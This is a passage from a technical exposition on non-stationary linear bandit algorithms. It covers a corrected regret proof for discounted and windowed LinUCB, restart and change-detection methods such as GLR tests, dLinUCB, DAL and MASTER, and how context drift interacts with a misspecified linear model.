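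To show this, Cheung and colleagues compared M with V^(−1/2)AₚV^(−1/2), a symmetric matrix that never gives a negative number when multiplied on both sides by the same vector z. M has the same characteristic polynomial, and so the same eigenvalues. They concluded that zᵀMz is never negative either, and used this to limit how much M can stretch a vector. This doesn't follow, because M is generally not symmetric. In a counterexample from Zhao and colleagues, the identity matrix and the matrix with rows (1, −10) and (0, 1) both have the characteristic polynomial (x − 1)². But with z = (1, 1), multiplying on both sides gives 2 for the identity matrix and −8 for the other.

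Touati and Vincent (2020), in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes*, give the same pair of matrices and add a case that can occur in a bandit problem. A learner with λ = 1 plays the action (1, 0) and then the action (1, 1). V has rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), and M for the first round has rows (0.4, 0) and (−0.2, 0). For z = (1, 5), zᵀMz is −0.6. This negative value refutes the argument, but the claim it was meant to prove still holds in this example, because M shrinks every vector to less than half its length.

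Zhao and colleagues showed that the claim itself is false. In their example, the learner plays one action for the first third of a block and a nearly identical one for the rest. With 3,000 rounds, the actions are about (0.032, 0.9995) and (0.022, 0.9997), and M makes some vectors 5.85 times as long. With 30,000 rounds the factor is 18.5, and in general it is at least 0.0564√H for a block of H rounds.

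For example, suppose the second entry of θ falls by 0.1 when the learner switches actions. The regression fits a single θ to all 3,000 rewards. The two actions are almost the same, but their average rewards differ by about 0.1. They differ noticeably only in the first feature, and only by 0.009, so explaining the gap through that feature alone would take a weight of about 11. The penalty keeps the weight much smaller, but the estimate of the first entry is still off by 0.58, even though that entry of θ never changed.

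Touati and Vincent credit Peng Zhao with noticing the gap first, and say the two groups found the same repair independently. They also say that Cheung and colleagues acknowledged the mistake in a revised version and added the assumption that the actions are orthogonal. The running example satisfies this assumption because each story has its own entry in θ. V and Aₚ are then diagonal, the entries of M really are fractions, and the original bound for windows holds. The assumption doesn't cover actions with overlapping features, which are the main reason to use a linear model.

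### The repaired guarantee

The repair limits how much a movement of θ can be magnified. For an action a of length at most 1, the effect of the step after round p is at most the length of the step times the sum of |aᵀV⁻¹aₛ| over the rounds s up to p. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is no larger than

√(H·aᵀV⁻¹a) · √(ΣₛaₛᵀV⁻¹aₛ).

The first factor is at most √(H/λ), because the penalty contributes λI to V. The sum in the second factor is at most the trace of V⁻¹Σₛaₛaₛᵀ, where s ranges over all rounds of the block. That matrix has d eigenvalues, none above 1, so its trace is at most d and the second factor is at most √d. Each movement of θ therefore distorts the estimated reward by at most √(dH/λ) times the length of the movement.

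With λ = 1, the drift part of the regret rises from the order of H·P_T to the order of √d·H^(3/2)·P_T. The noise part is still dT/√H. Balancing them gives

H = d^(1/4)·√(T/P_T),

and a regret of order d^(7/8)·T^(3/4)·P_T^(1/4). The same rate applies to windows, discounting and restarts, and the algorithms themselves don't change. Wang and colleagues reduce the factor d^(7/8) to d^(3/4) by setting the penalty to λ = d and the discount factor to γ = 1 − √(P_T/(dT)).

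The counterexample leaves open whether forgetting can reach the better rate. It prescribes the learner's actions and shows that M can then be large, but it doesn't show that D-LinUCB or RestartUCB would choose those actions, or would lose much reward by doing so. In the example with 3,000 rounds, the large error is in the first entry of the estimate, about which the learner has almost no data. If the action (1, 0) were available, its bonus would be 97 per cent of the bonus for an untried action, which would strongly favour trying it. For the action the learner is already playing, the estimated reward is wrong by only about 0.03.

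Zhao and colleagues write that they do not know whether the remaining gap comes from the analysis or the algorithm. Touati and Vincent also call the question open, although they write in their conclusion that their work shows forgetting is not optimal. Their result is only an upper bound on the regret, so it cannot show this.

The gap between the rates is also fairly small. Ignoring the dependence on d, the repaired bound is larger than the original by a factor of (T/P_T)^(1/12), which is about 2.2 if θ moves by 0.0001 per round on average and about 3.2 if it moves by 0.000001.

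### What the formulas recommend

The difference matters more for tuning. In one simulation, Russac and colleagues moved θ a quarter turn around the unit circle over 3,000 rounds, then held it still for another 3,000, so T = 6,000, d = 2 and P_T = 1.57.

| Setting | Formula | Recommended length |
|---|---|---|
| Effective memory, Russac and colleagues | (dT/P_T)^(2/3) | 388 rounds |
| Restart period, Zhao and colleagues | d^(1/4)·√(T/P_T) | 73 rounds |
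| Effective memory, Wang and colleagues | √(dT/P_T) | 87 rounds |

The repaired analysis recommends a shorter memory because it assumes that each movement of θ can do more damage. A memory of 73 rounds would not necessarily work better than one of 388 in the simulation. While θ is turning, it moves by about 0.0005 per round, so a discounted estimate with an effective memory of 388 rounds would lag by about 0.2, compared with 0.04 for 73 rounds. But the shorter memory would make the noise error 2.3 times larger, and the longer memory would be better during the second half of the run, once the data from the turn had faded.

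The constants that the formulas leave out are large. With λ, L, S and σ all equal to 1, the full bound of Zhao and colleagues for a restart period of 73 rounds comes to about 39,000, of which about 36,000 comes from the noise part. A learner that picked the worst possible action in every round could lose at most 12,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a run of this length.

In their simulations, Zhao and colleagues multiplied the recommended memory length by ten. The formulas are more useful for deciding how the memory should change with the speed of drift than for choosing its starting length, which has to come from data. If θ starts to move four times as fast, the original formula shortens the memory by a factor of 2.5 and the repaired one by a factor of 2.

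### Treating drift as misspecification

In July 2026, Hu and colleagues proved that other algorithms reach the better rate, even if the available actions change from round to round. Their approach also divides time into blocks but avoids the step that failed.

The analysis treats θ as if it kept its starting value throughout a block of n rounds. If θ travels a distance P_I during the block and no feature vector is longer than L, this makes the expected reward of any action wrong by at most ε = L·P_I. The block then looks like a bandit problem with a fixed θ and rewards that are not quite linear. This is a case of misspecification, a mismatch between the true rewards and every model the learner can fit.

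The action that looks best under the frozen θ can be worse than the truly best action by at most 2ε, so using it as the standard of comparison costs at most 2εn over the block. There are already algorithms for misspecified bandits with a regret of order d√n + √d·n·ε. Using such an algorithm in blocks of Δ rounds, and restarting it each time, gives a total regret of order

dT/√Δ + √d·L·Δ·P_T.

The drift part of the regret bound now grows linearly with Δ, whereas in the repaired analysis of LinUCB it grows as H^(3/2). The best block length is Δ = (√d·T/(L·P_T))^(2/3), and the regret is of order L^(1/3)·d^(5/6)·T^(2/3)·P_T^(1/3), plus the d√T regret that a learner would have without drift. In the quarter-turn example with L = 1, the formula gives a block length of about 308 rounds.

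The total movement of θ may be known in advance, but the amount in each block is not. The algorithm of Hu and colleagues therefore runs several base learners, each of which uses a different value of ε. These values double from 1/n up to the largest possible error, so a block of 308 rounds needs about ten base learners. Each one draws its action at random instead of playing the action with the highest score, and a larger ε spreads its choices more widely. In every round, a master algorithm picks a base learner at random, and the probability of picking those that earn more gradually rises.

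If each round offers only K actions, it is enough to restart SupLinUCB, a later variant of LinUCB that is easier to analyse. SupLinUCB sorts past rounds into stages and discards actions whose scores fall too far behind. It compares scores in a stage only after the uncertainty of every remaining action has dropped below that stage's threshold. It also adds a round to a stage only if the action played was still uncertain, which limits how many rounds a stage can contain. Together, these rules limit the mismatch's effect on any comparison to order √d·ε, apart from a factor that depends on log K. The repaired analysis of LinUCB has no such limit and includes an error that grows with √H.

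These results require the path length, or an upper bound on it, to be known in advance. They also assume that the path of θ is fixed before the learner starts, so it doesn't depend on the learner's actions. A recommender that changes its readers' tastes by what it shows them violates this assumption. The proof for the first algorithm needs this assumption because ε must be a fixed number at the start of each block. If the learner's random choices influenced the drift, ε would depend on them too.

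In the first algorithm, the available actions can depend on the past, as when an advertiser limits how often one person sees an ad. For SupLinUCB, the contexts and available actions must also be fixed in advance.

Earlier methods had reached the better rate for a fixed set of actions. With a fixed set, one action can remain the best for a whole block if θ doesn't change, which simplifies the comparison. The set isn't fixed on a news site, where stories and visitors change. *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026), which studies curved reward models, therefore lists whether each known bound allows the action set to vary. It marks some bounds as proved only for fixed sets, although their proofs appear to work for varying sets too.

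Hu and colleagues do not test their algorithms in simulations. Their general bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of d^(1/6), which is less than 2 for 50 features. They show that the better rate is achievable, but not whether D-LinUCB achieves it.

### When the path length is unknown

All of these formulas contain P_T, which a learner cannot know until the run ends. Cheung and colleagues proposed bandits-over-bandits, which treats the choice of memory as a separate bandit problem. Zhao and colleagues combined it with restarts, and Wang and colleagues used it to choose the discount factor.

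In the version with restarts, the learner divides the T rounds into episodes of about d√T rounds and prepares a list of candidate restart periods, each about twice as long as the one before. At the start of each episode, a second bandit algorithm picks a candidate. RestartUCB runs with that period until the episode ends, and the second algorithm receives the episode's total reward as feedback.

The second algorithm is Exp3, which chooses among the candidates at random and raises the probability of those that have done well. It does not assume that a candidate's rewards stay the same. This matters because an episode with little drift will produce a better total reward than one with a lot of drift, whichever period the learner is using.

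For the quarter-turn example, with S = 1, the episodes last 155 rounds and the candidates are 1, 2, 4, 9, 19, 38, 76 and 152 rounds. The 76-round candidate is close to the recommended 73. But the run has only 39 episodes, so Exp3 can try each candidate about five times on average. In a run of a million rounds, it would have 500 episodes for 11 candidates.

The search adds regret of order √d·T^(3/4). Zhao and colleagues conclude that the total regret has the same order as if the path length P_T were known. This is true unless P_T is very small, but the search adds regret even when nothing changes. Over a million unchanging rounds, leaving out d, it adds about 31,600, while ordinary LinUCB would have a total regret of about 1,000. With two features, the longest candidate period is only about 1,200 rounds, so the algorithm keeps discarding good data however stable the rewards are.

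The search adds a T^(3/4) term to the regret bound, which is more noticeable next to the better rate of T^(2/3)·P_T^(1/3). The search term is the larger of the two whenever P_T is below T^(1/4), which is about 32 for a million rounds. MASTER, an algorithm that restarts when it detects a change, avoids this extra term, but its guarantee for linear bandits requires a fixed set of actions.

The regret guarantee for bandits-over-bandits also compares it only with the best single memory length for the whole run. If long quiet periods alternate with bursts of drift, that length is a compromise between the two. A learner could in principle adjust γ in every round, but Wang and colleagues describe this as an open problem, because one new observation per round is too little to tell whether γ should change.

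### The permanent cost of steady drift

Under these guarantees, the average loss per round goes to zero only if P_T grows more slowly than T, so the drift must slow down or become rarer over time. In many applications, such as recommending articles to readers, there is no reason to expect that to happen just because the system has been running for a long time.

Suppose θ keeps moving by 0.0001 per round, so that P_T = 0.0001·T. Leaving out d and constants, the better rate becomes

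T^(2/3)·(0.0001·T)^(1/3) ≈ 0.05·T,

and the repaired rate for discounting, windows and restarts becomes

T^(3/4)·(0.0001·T)^(1/4) = 0.1·T.

These bounds therefore allow an average loss of about 0.05 per round under the better rate and 0.1 under the repaired one, however long the learner runs. Additional rounds don't help because old data lose their value as fast as new data arrive. The learner's memory is about 460 rounds under the better rate and 100 under the repaired one, so after a million rounds it has no more useful data than after 10,000. The loss would halve if the drift were eight times slower under the better rate, or sixteen times slower under the repaired one.

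Whether a loss of 0.05 per round is large depends on the rewards. If 60 per cent of visitors click on the best story, the loss is moderate. If only 5 per cent do, a learner that received no clicks at all would lose 0.05 per round, so a bound of that size guarantees nothing.

The lower bound implies that every algorithm incurs a loss of this order in at least one environment with the same amount of drift. But the hard environments used to prove the bound change direction at random, so past movements don't help predict the next one. If θ moved in a straight line at a constant speed, a learner designed for such motion could estimate the speed and extrapolate. D-LinUCB would keep lagging behind by the same distance, because discounting reduces the weight of old observations without using them to predict θ's next position.

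## Detecting a change and restarting

Discounting reduces the weight of old data at a constant rate, whether or not anything has changed. A learner with a change detector instead keeps all its data until the rewards give strong evidence of a change, then discards the data and starts again. During a long stable period, it can learn as accurately as ordinary LinUCB. It loses reward when it detects a change late, misses one or raises a false alarm, and when it uses rounds to check actions it would not otherwise choose.

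### How a detector decides

Suppose a learner has shown one story n times. To check whether the story's click rate changed after the first s showings, it compares the average reward of those showings with the average of the other n − s. The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test measures how much better two separate averages fit the data than a single one. For normally distributed noise with σ = ½, the result is

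G = 2·(s(n − s)/n)·D²,

where D is the difference between the two averages. The learner doesn't know when a change might have happened, so it calculates G for every possible s. It raises an alarm if the largest G reaches a threshold, and otherwise repeats the calculation after the next showing.

The GLR test generalises the older cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which adds up the evidence for a shift of one particular size. That size must be specified in advance, whereas the GLR test estimates the average rewards before and after the change from the data.

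A low threshold gives quick alarms but also many false ones. In the table's scenario, the click rate stays stable for 1,000 showings and then falls suddenly.

| Threshold | False crossings expected before the fall | Showings to detect a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 | Showings to detect a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7,100 | 5 | 177 |
| 6 | 270 | 9 | 429 |
| 15 | 0.02 | 22 | 3,000 |

The learner makes about 500,000 comparisons during the stable period, and the second column gives the number in which noise alone would push G over the threshold. These crossings come in clusters because successive comparisons share most of their data. With a threshold of 3, the learner would still restart repeatedly when nothing had changed. With a threshold of 15, the probability of any false alarm is at most about 2 per cent, but detection takes 17 more showings after the large fall and over 2,800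 more after the small one.

A detector also needs enough data from before the change. In this example, s is 1,000 and s(n − s)/n is always less than s, so G can never exceed 20 for a fall of 0.1, however long the learner waits. If a change comes soon after a restart, the detector may have too little earlier data to detect it.

*Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2025) uses the threshold ln(4n^(3/2)/δ) in its experiments, where δ is the permitted probability of a false alarm. The threshold rises slowly with n to allow for the growing number of comparisons. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, it is 14.7. The paper's proofs require a higher threshold, which would be about 60 here. The detector would then take 93 showings instead of 21 to detect the large fall, and would never detect the small one.

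### Forced exploration

Suppose again that the featured story stays at 0.5 while a neglected one rises from 0.3 to 0.9. No test can detect this change if the learner never shows the neglected story. UCB-1 does retry it occasionally, but Huang and colleagues point out that a detector needs about log T observations, which UCB-1 could take a large part of the run to collect.

Forced exploration means trying actions on a fixed schedule, whatever their estimated value. Say the learner shows the neglected story once every q rounds. Each of these showings costs 0.2 while the story is still worse. After the story improves, the detector needs 22 showings to notice, or 22q rounds, and the learner loses 0.4 in each of them. If the improvement comes after 100,000 rounds, the total cost is about

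20,000/q + 8.8q.

The loss is 2,088 for q = 10 and 8,820 for q = 1,000, with a minimum of about 839 at q = 48. The best interval and the minimum loss both grow with the square root of the length of the stable period, so a stable period four times as long would double them.

*Multiscale Non-stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack, 2020) applies this idea to LinUCB with separate weights for each story. Before the run starts, the algorithm randomly reserves a share √(log T/T) of all T rounds for each story. With a million rounds and twenty stories, that is about 3,700 rounds per story, or 7 per cent of all rounds in total. The detector fits one regression to the reserved rounds before a possible change, one to those after it and one to all of them. It signals a change when the rewards predicted by the separate fits differ enough from those predicted by the joint fit.

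In the analysis by Ding and colleagues, the length of a stable period times the squared size of the change must be at least of order √(T·log T). A change half as large therefore needs stable periods four times as long. Their algorithm also ignores an alarm if the contexts before and after the suspected change are too different. This prevents some false alarms, but it may also ignore a correct alarm if tastes and readership change together.

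### A pool of models in dLinUCB

dLinUCB, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, has no forced exploration. It keeps a pool of LinUCB models and checks how well each one predicts the rewards that come in.

In every round, dLinUCB compares each model's prediction for the chosen action with the observed reward. A prediction counts as an error if it misses by more than B + ε, where B is the model's own confidence bound and ε allows for noise in a single reward. The "badness" of a model is its share of errors over the last τ rounds, or since its creation if that is more recent. With no change, the expected badness is at most δ₁, a small number set in advance. The algorithm then works as follows:

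1. It picks the model with the lowest badness, after subtracting an allowance that is larger for newer models, and lets that model choose the action.
2. It gives the observed reward to every model that predicted it within the error limit. The others skip the update, so an outdated model doesn't slowly blend old and new data.
3. It discards any model whose badness reaches δ₁ + √(ln(1/δ₂)/(2τ)), where δ₂ is the permitted probability of discarding a good model.
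4. It creates a new, empty model if every existing one is above a similar limit, which can be lower than the limit for discarding.

With τ = 200 and δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.05, dLinUCB discards a model when its error rate exceeds 0.137, which takes 28 errors in 200 rounds. It drops the old model within 28 rounds if a change makes every prediction wrong, and within about 140 rounds if the change makes one prediction in five wrong.

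This test works well only when rewards have little noise. For normally distributed noise, ε is about 1.96σ. Wu and colleagues used σ = 0.05 in their main simulation, so ε was about 0.1. Their changes moved rewards by more than 0.9. For a story that half of all visitors click on, σ is 0.5 and ε is 0.98, so almost no prediction between 0 and 1 could count as an error, whether or not the visitor clicked. The GLR test avoids this problem by averaging many rewards before comparing them. In later simulations by other researchers, dLinUCB missed changes.

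Wu and colleagues assume that each change noticeably affects at least a certain share of actions. The learner then doesn't need forced exploration, because it will probably already be choosing some of the affected actions. If the only change is that a story the learner isn't choosing improves, the models' predictions for the stories it does choose stay correct and their badness stays low, so the algorithm doesn't detect the change.

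The regret bound is of order Γ_T·√S, where Γ_T is the number of changes and S is the length of the longest stable period. This equals √(Γ_T·T) when the stable periods have equal length, but is much weaker when their lengths differ. For example, with 100 changes in a million rounds and one stable period of 500,000 rounds, Γ_T·√S is about 71,000, while √(Γ_T·T) is 10,000, ignoring logarithms.

In the simulation, rewards changed every 800 rounds, and dLinUCB had a regret of 66 after 5,000 rounds, compared with 386 for LinUCB. On Yahoo's news data, dLinUCB with one pool of models shared by all users got about 50 per cent more clicks than a single LinUCB model. But Wu and colleagues found that the models in the pool closely matched groups of similar users, so some of the gain probably came from personalisation, which would have helped even if nobody's tastes had changed.

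### Separating the learner from the detector

Huang and colleagues combine a standard bandit algorithm with a separate change detector and a schedule of forced exploration to handle piecewise-stationary rewards, and call the result a detection-augmented bandit (DAB) procedure. The learner ignores context. It plays each action once at regular intervals and otherwise follows the bandit algorithm. If the detector raises an alarm for any action, the learner deletes the data for all actions and restarts.

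The bandit algorithm does not use the rewards from forced plays. This wastes some data, but the algorithm then behaves exactly as it would in a stationary problem, so its existing regret guarantee applies between restarts. The total regret is at most the sum of five terms, which account for false alarms, late alarms, the bandit algorithm's own regret in each stable period, the delay before each alarm, and forced exploration.

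If a learner with K actions spends a share α of its rounds on forced exploration, this adds at most αT times the largest possible loss per round to the regret. Each action gets a forced play about every K/α rounds, and the detector needs about log T of these plays, so detection delays add at most about Γ_T·(K/α)·log T. These two amounts are equal at α = √(K·Γ_T·log T/T). The learner doesn't know Γ_T, so Huang and colleagues replace it with k, one more than the number of alarms so far, which makes the learner explore more after each alarm. The resulting regret is of order √(K·Γ_T·T·log T), and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a factor of √log T.

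This guarantee requires every change to shift the average reward of at least one action by some minimum amount. It also requires stable periods long enough for the detector to collect data before and after each change. Missing one change could lead to missing the next, and the proof treats any missed change as if the learner incurred the maximum loss for the rest of the run.

The experiments, with five actions, 100,000 rounds and changes of 0.1 to 0.4, fall far outside these conditions. With the exploration constant that Huang and colleagues use, forced plays come in groups of five about every 4,200 rounds. Under the formula for G, detecting a change of 0.1 requires more than 900 forced plays of one action, which would take over 3.7 million rounds. In practice, the detector also uses rewards from ordinary play, and the procedure works well. The table shows the average regret of UCB-1 and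 of a DAB procedure that combines a GLR test with klUCB, an algorithm related to UCB-1 with a tighter bonus.

| Average rounds between changes | UCB-1 | DAB with klUCB |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 17,044 | 13,247 |
| 316 | 13,877 | 6,191 |
| 1,004 | 12,635 | 3,671 |
| 10,197 | 7,563 | 972 |

The calmest setting had 9.6 changes per run on average, and the detector found 7.7 of them. The most volatile had about 3,164, of which it found 176, yet regret was lower than for UCB-1. After missing a change, the detector usually recovered within a few more changes, except in the most volatile settings. GLR-klUCB, an earlier algorithm with the same two components, did about as well, with a regret of 976 in the calmest setting. The modular design makes the proof more general but doesn't noticeably improve performance. Huang and colleagues did not include discounting or sliding windows in this comparison.

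The evidence that forced exploration helps in practice is weak. In a test with ten million rounds, regret was 20,729 with it and 22,260 without it, but that difference is smaller than its standard error of about 1,700, based on 20 runs of each version. In *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) got lower regret without forced exploration over 100,000 rounds.

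In a harder test, the worst action became the best at each change and all others stayed the same. With about ten changes per run, GLR-klUCB raised only 1.5 alarms on average despite its forced exploration. The changes were small as well as hidden, so missing one reduced the reward per round only slightly.

### Extending the design to larger problems

Trying every action regularly is impractical when there are thousands. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) extended the design to nine kinds of bandit problem, including linear and contextual ones. Detection Augmented Learning (DAL) limits forced plays to a small set of probe actions, chosen so that any relevant change will affect at least one of them.

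In a linear bandit with d features, the learner can check for changes by probing only d linearly independent actions. If θ changes, the expected reward of at least one of them must change too, because a nonzero change in θ can't be orthogonal to all d. In the linear test, ten probes therefore cover 100 actions. The change in a probe's reward can still be too small to detect in a reasonable time, so the guarantee again assumes a minimum size of change and long enough stable periods. Under these conditions the regret is of order d·√(Γ_T·T), and the learner doesn't need to know Γ_T.

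The contextual version is much more demanding because it assumes a finite number of contexts and keeps a separate reward history for each pair of context and probe. The contextual test has 1,000 contexts and 100 actions, which makes 100,000 pairs, but it runs for only 50,000 rounds, so the theorem cannot explain good results there.

The prescribed forced exploration doesn't explain much of DAL's performance in the linear test either. Under the paper's formula, the learner plays the ten probes once after each restart and then not again for about 165,000 rounds, unless an alarm restarts the schedule sooner. The detectors in these runs also used the rewards from the learner's own choices, which must have provided most of the evidence. DAL had the lowest regret in all the piecewise-stationary simulations, and its advantage was largest when stable periods were long. On nine real datasets, it was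 the best method or close to it.

In a separate experiment, detectors using forced plays alone found 5.1 of an average 9.3 changes over 50,000 rounds, with an average delay of 1,624 rounds. When a second bandit algorithm chose the probes, favouring those whose rewards already suggested a change, detections rose to 6.3 and the delay fell to 1,030 rounds, but regret stayed about the same. Over a million rounds, choosing probes this way reduced regret from 20,989 to 18,320.

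### MASTER and its critics

Wei and Luo introduced MASTER in 2021 to handle both sudden changes and gradual drift without knowing the amount of either. It can adapt many standard learning algorithms to non-stationary problems. It regularly starts fresh copies of the base algorithm instead of forcing individual actions. These copies explore all actions again because they have no data.

MASTER divides time into blocks of 2ⁿ rounds. One copy of the base algorithm spans the whole block. For each shorter length 2ᵐ, MASTER divides the block into slots of that length and starts a fresh copy in each slot with a probability of about √(2ᵐ/2ⁿ). In a block of 1,024 rounds, there are 64 slots of 16 rounds, each with a probability of 1/8, so about eight get a copy. When several copies overlap, only the shortest one runs, and the others pause and keep their data. Short copies can reveal large changes quickly,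 and the longer ones collect enough data to detect small changes.

Each copy produces an optimistic estimate of the best available reward. MASTER uses these estimates in two tests and restarts if either is triggered. The first tests for improvement by checking whether a finished copy earned far more than the lowest estimate so far in the block. The second tests for deterioration by checking whether rewards in the block have been far below the estimates on average.

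For these tests to be reliable in theory, their thresholds must be high. In their 2024 analysis, Gerogiannis and colleagues show that the threshold for improvements is at least

54·(log₂T + 1)·ln(T/δ)/√T,

where δ, the permitted probability of failure, is below 1. Rewards and estimates both lie between 0 and 1, so the difference between them can't be larger than 1. For a million rounds, however, the threshold is at least 15.6. It does not fall to 1 until T is about 1.24 billion. The threshold for deterioration is a third as high, so by the same calculation that test could fire from about 80 million rounds. These are best cases, with δ close to 1 and the largest possible change in reward. With the formula that Wei and Luo propose for a bandit with two actions, the minimum for both tests is 143 billion rounds.

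MASTER's regret bound is also too large to be informative over a million rounds. It is at least 1.4 billion, although a learner can't lose more than a million. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that the bound stays above the worst possible regret until T, the number of rounds, reaches about 4 × 10¹⁴.

In simulations of 100,000 rounds, with 4,000 runs for each setting, MASTER raised no alarms. Its regret was close to that of an algorithm that restarted at random in 5 per cent of rounds. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, MASTER's regret hardly fell as changes became less frequent. With about ten changes per run, its regret was 13,289, compared with 7,563 for UCB-1, which doesn't adapt to changes. MASTER's extra copies kept exploring, but their results never triggered a restart.

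In April 2026, *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) raised a more serious objection, reporting an error in the proof of MASTER's regret bound. Wei and Luo condition on an event that changes the probability that MASTER starts a copy in a given slot, but they still use the unconditional probability. The regret bound depends on this step, and the critics believe it cannot be repaired. The bound could still be true, but it no longer has a valid proof.

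MASTER's critics have their own competing methods, including DARLING, which applies the detection-augmented design to reinforcement learning, where actions also affect future situations. But anyone can check their threshold calculation in a few lines. In their October 2026 paper on DAL, they still treat MASTER's proof as invalid and compare DAL with MASTER only in experiments. They also list ADA-OPKB, a more specialised algorithm for linear and kernel bandits, as reaching the rate d·√(Γ_T·T) without knowing the number of changes.

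### When to detect and when to forget

Detection has the greatest advantage over discounting when changes are large and rare. Suppose a story has averaged 0.8 clicks per showing over 10,000 showings and then falls to 0.2, while an alternative earns 0.5. A GLR detector with δ = 0.05 needs about 26 showings to detect the drop, which loses about 8 clicks, plus those lost while relearning. A discounted learner would need an effective memory of about 5,000 rounds to estimate the story's click rate as precisely as an average of 10,000 showings. With that memory, it would take about 3,500 rounds to switch to the alternative and would lose about 1,000 clicks. With a shorter memory, it would switch sooner, but its estimates would be noisier throughout the stable period.

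A detector can be too slow to help with small changes. Suppose the story falls from 0.5 to 0.4 after 1,000 showings and the alternative earns 0.45. Ignoring the exploration bonus, ordinary LinUCB switches after about 1,000 more showings, while a detector with a threshold of 15 would need 3,000 to raise an alarm. A discounted learner with γ = 0.99 switches after about 69.

Gradual drift is difficult to detect because no single moment separates old data from new. If a story's average reward falls by 0.0001 per round and the learner shows it every round, then after n rounds the averages before and after any dividing point differ by 0.0001·n/2. G is largest when the dividing point is in the middle, where it equals n³·0.0001²/8. With δ = 0.05, G reaches the threshold after about 2,340 rounds. By then the reward has fallen by 0.23, and the learner's average is too high by 0.12. A discounted learner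 with the best memory for this drift, 146 rounds, has a typical total error of about 0.04.

The time to an alarm is proportional to the speed of drift to the power −2/3, up to a logarithmic factor, as is the best memory length for discounting. A detector therefore adapts to the speed of drift without anyone measuring it, but in this example it keeps data about sixteen times too long.

Drift is harder to detect in an action the learner rarely chooses. If the learner shows a story once every 100 rounds and the story's reward rises by 0.0001 per round, the detector needs about 97 showings to detect the change. That takes 9,700 rounds, in which the reward would rise by 0.97, nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

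Detection did better than these calculations suggest in the one direct comparison under varying speeds of drift. Gerogiannis and colleagues moved θ by a small random step every round and compared DAL with the discounted algorithm of Wang and colleagues. At the smallest step sizes, discounting had 7.3 times DAL's regret in one test with a curved reward model and 3.4 times in another. In the linear test, discounting was better only when the maximum step exceeded about 0.1. With steps that large, θ typically drifts a distance of 1, the radius of its permitted region, in about 140 rounds.

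The way they tuned the discount factor probably explains part of this result. They gave the discounted algorithm the true path length, but random steps mostly cancel out, so the path is much longer than the distance between where θ starts and ends. For a maximum step of 0.01 and five features, Wang and colleagues' formula gives a memory of only about 24 rounds. Over 24 rounds, the path length is about 0.2, while θ typically ends up 0.04 from where it started. A longer memory would reduce the noise in the estimates and add little drift error.

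## Drift in the contexts

If θ stays the same and only the mix of visitors changes, discounting old data is unnecessary, provided LinUCB's linear model is correct. In *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved a regret bound for a version of LinUCB, and the bound holds for any sequence of contexts.

With a constant θ, the estimate's error comes only from noise and the penalty. The contexts affect only which directions the data cover, and the exploration bonus already accounts for that. If politics readers replace sports fans overnight, aᵀV⁻¹a is large for the new readers, so LinUCB explores more until it has learned about them.

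The original derivation of LinUCB's bonus doesn't account for how the algorithm's choices depend on earlier rewards. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out this mistake and prove a confidence bound that allows for the dependence and holds in all rounds at once. The bound holds even if contexts depend on the learner's past choices, as long as they don't depend on the noise in the current reward.

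Unfamiliar contexts can't keep causing large losses, because each observation reduces the uncertainty in its own direction. Over n rounds, the sum of aᵀV⁻¹a for the chosen actions, with each round's term capped at 1, is at most 2d·ln(1 + nL²/(λd)). With six features, a million rounds and λ = L = 1, this bound is about 144. So aᵀV⁻¹a can exceed ½ in at most 288 of the million rounds, whatever order the visitors arrive in. The regret is of order d√n.

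Algorithms that rely on average accuracy need more stable contexts. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) studies learners that fit a reward model to one batch of data and use it for the next. Its extension to context drift assumes that the probability of every context stays between 1/A and A times a reference value. The average squared error of a model can then grow by a factor of at most A² from one batch to the next. With A = 3, a group that makes up 30 per cent of visitors in the reference mix can range from 10 to 90 per cent.

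### When the linear model is wrong

Drift in the contexts can change the best θ even when the reward function stays the same. Suppose the context is a single number x and the expected reward of an action is x². LinUCB fits a straight line, with one weight for x and one for a constant. The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. If x is uniform on [0, 1], both are 1/12 and the slope is 1. If x is uniform on [1, 2], the covariance is 1/4, the variance is still 1/12, and the slope is 3.

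The table gives the root-mean-square error of each line, ignoring noise and the penalty.

| Contexts in the data | Best-fitting line | Error on [0, 1] | Error on [1, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | x − 1/6 | 0.07 | 1.16 |
| [1, 2] | 3x − 13/6 | 1.16 | 0.07 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 2x − 2/3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

LinUCB's bonus does not account for this error, because its formula is derived for a correct linear model. After 10,000 rounds with x in [0, 1], the bonus at x = 2 is about 0.05α, or 0.12 with α = 2.36, but the estimate there is too low by 2.17.

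Forgetting helps when the contexts first move to [1, 2]. A discounted learner comes to fit the line for the new contexts, while LinUCB fits a compromise between old and new data. But the discounted learner does worse than LinUCB if the contexts then return to [0, 1]. Its line, 3x − 13/6, is negative for x below 0.72. If the only alternative is to do nothing and earn zero, the learner does nothing for those visitors, although the action never has a negative expected reward. Ignoring the bonus, it loses 0.13 per round at first, which is 38 per cent of what it could earn. LinUCB would lose 4 per cent with the compromise line.

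A change detector would also respond to the move from [0, 1] to [1, 2], since the old line is too low by 1 on average for the new contexts. The prediction errors alone can't show whether the reward function has changed or the model was wrong all along. Restarting would improve the fit in either case but would discard the data the learner needs if the old contexts return.

Misspecification can also increase when a block covers a wider range of contexts. In the analysis of Hu and colleagues, ε is the largest error of a single θ over all the contexts and actions in a block, and the misspecification term in their bound is proportional to ε. The best line for x² has a largest error of 0.125 on [0, 1] and 0.5 on [0, 2], so the term is four times as large for a block that covers [0, 2] as for one that covers only [0, 1].

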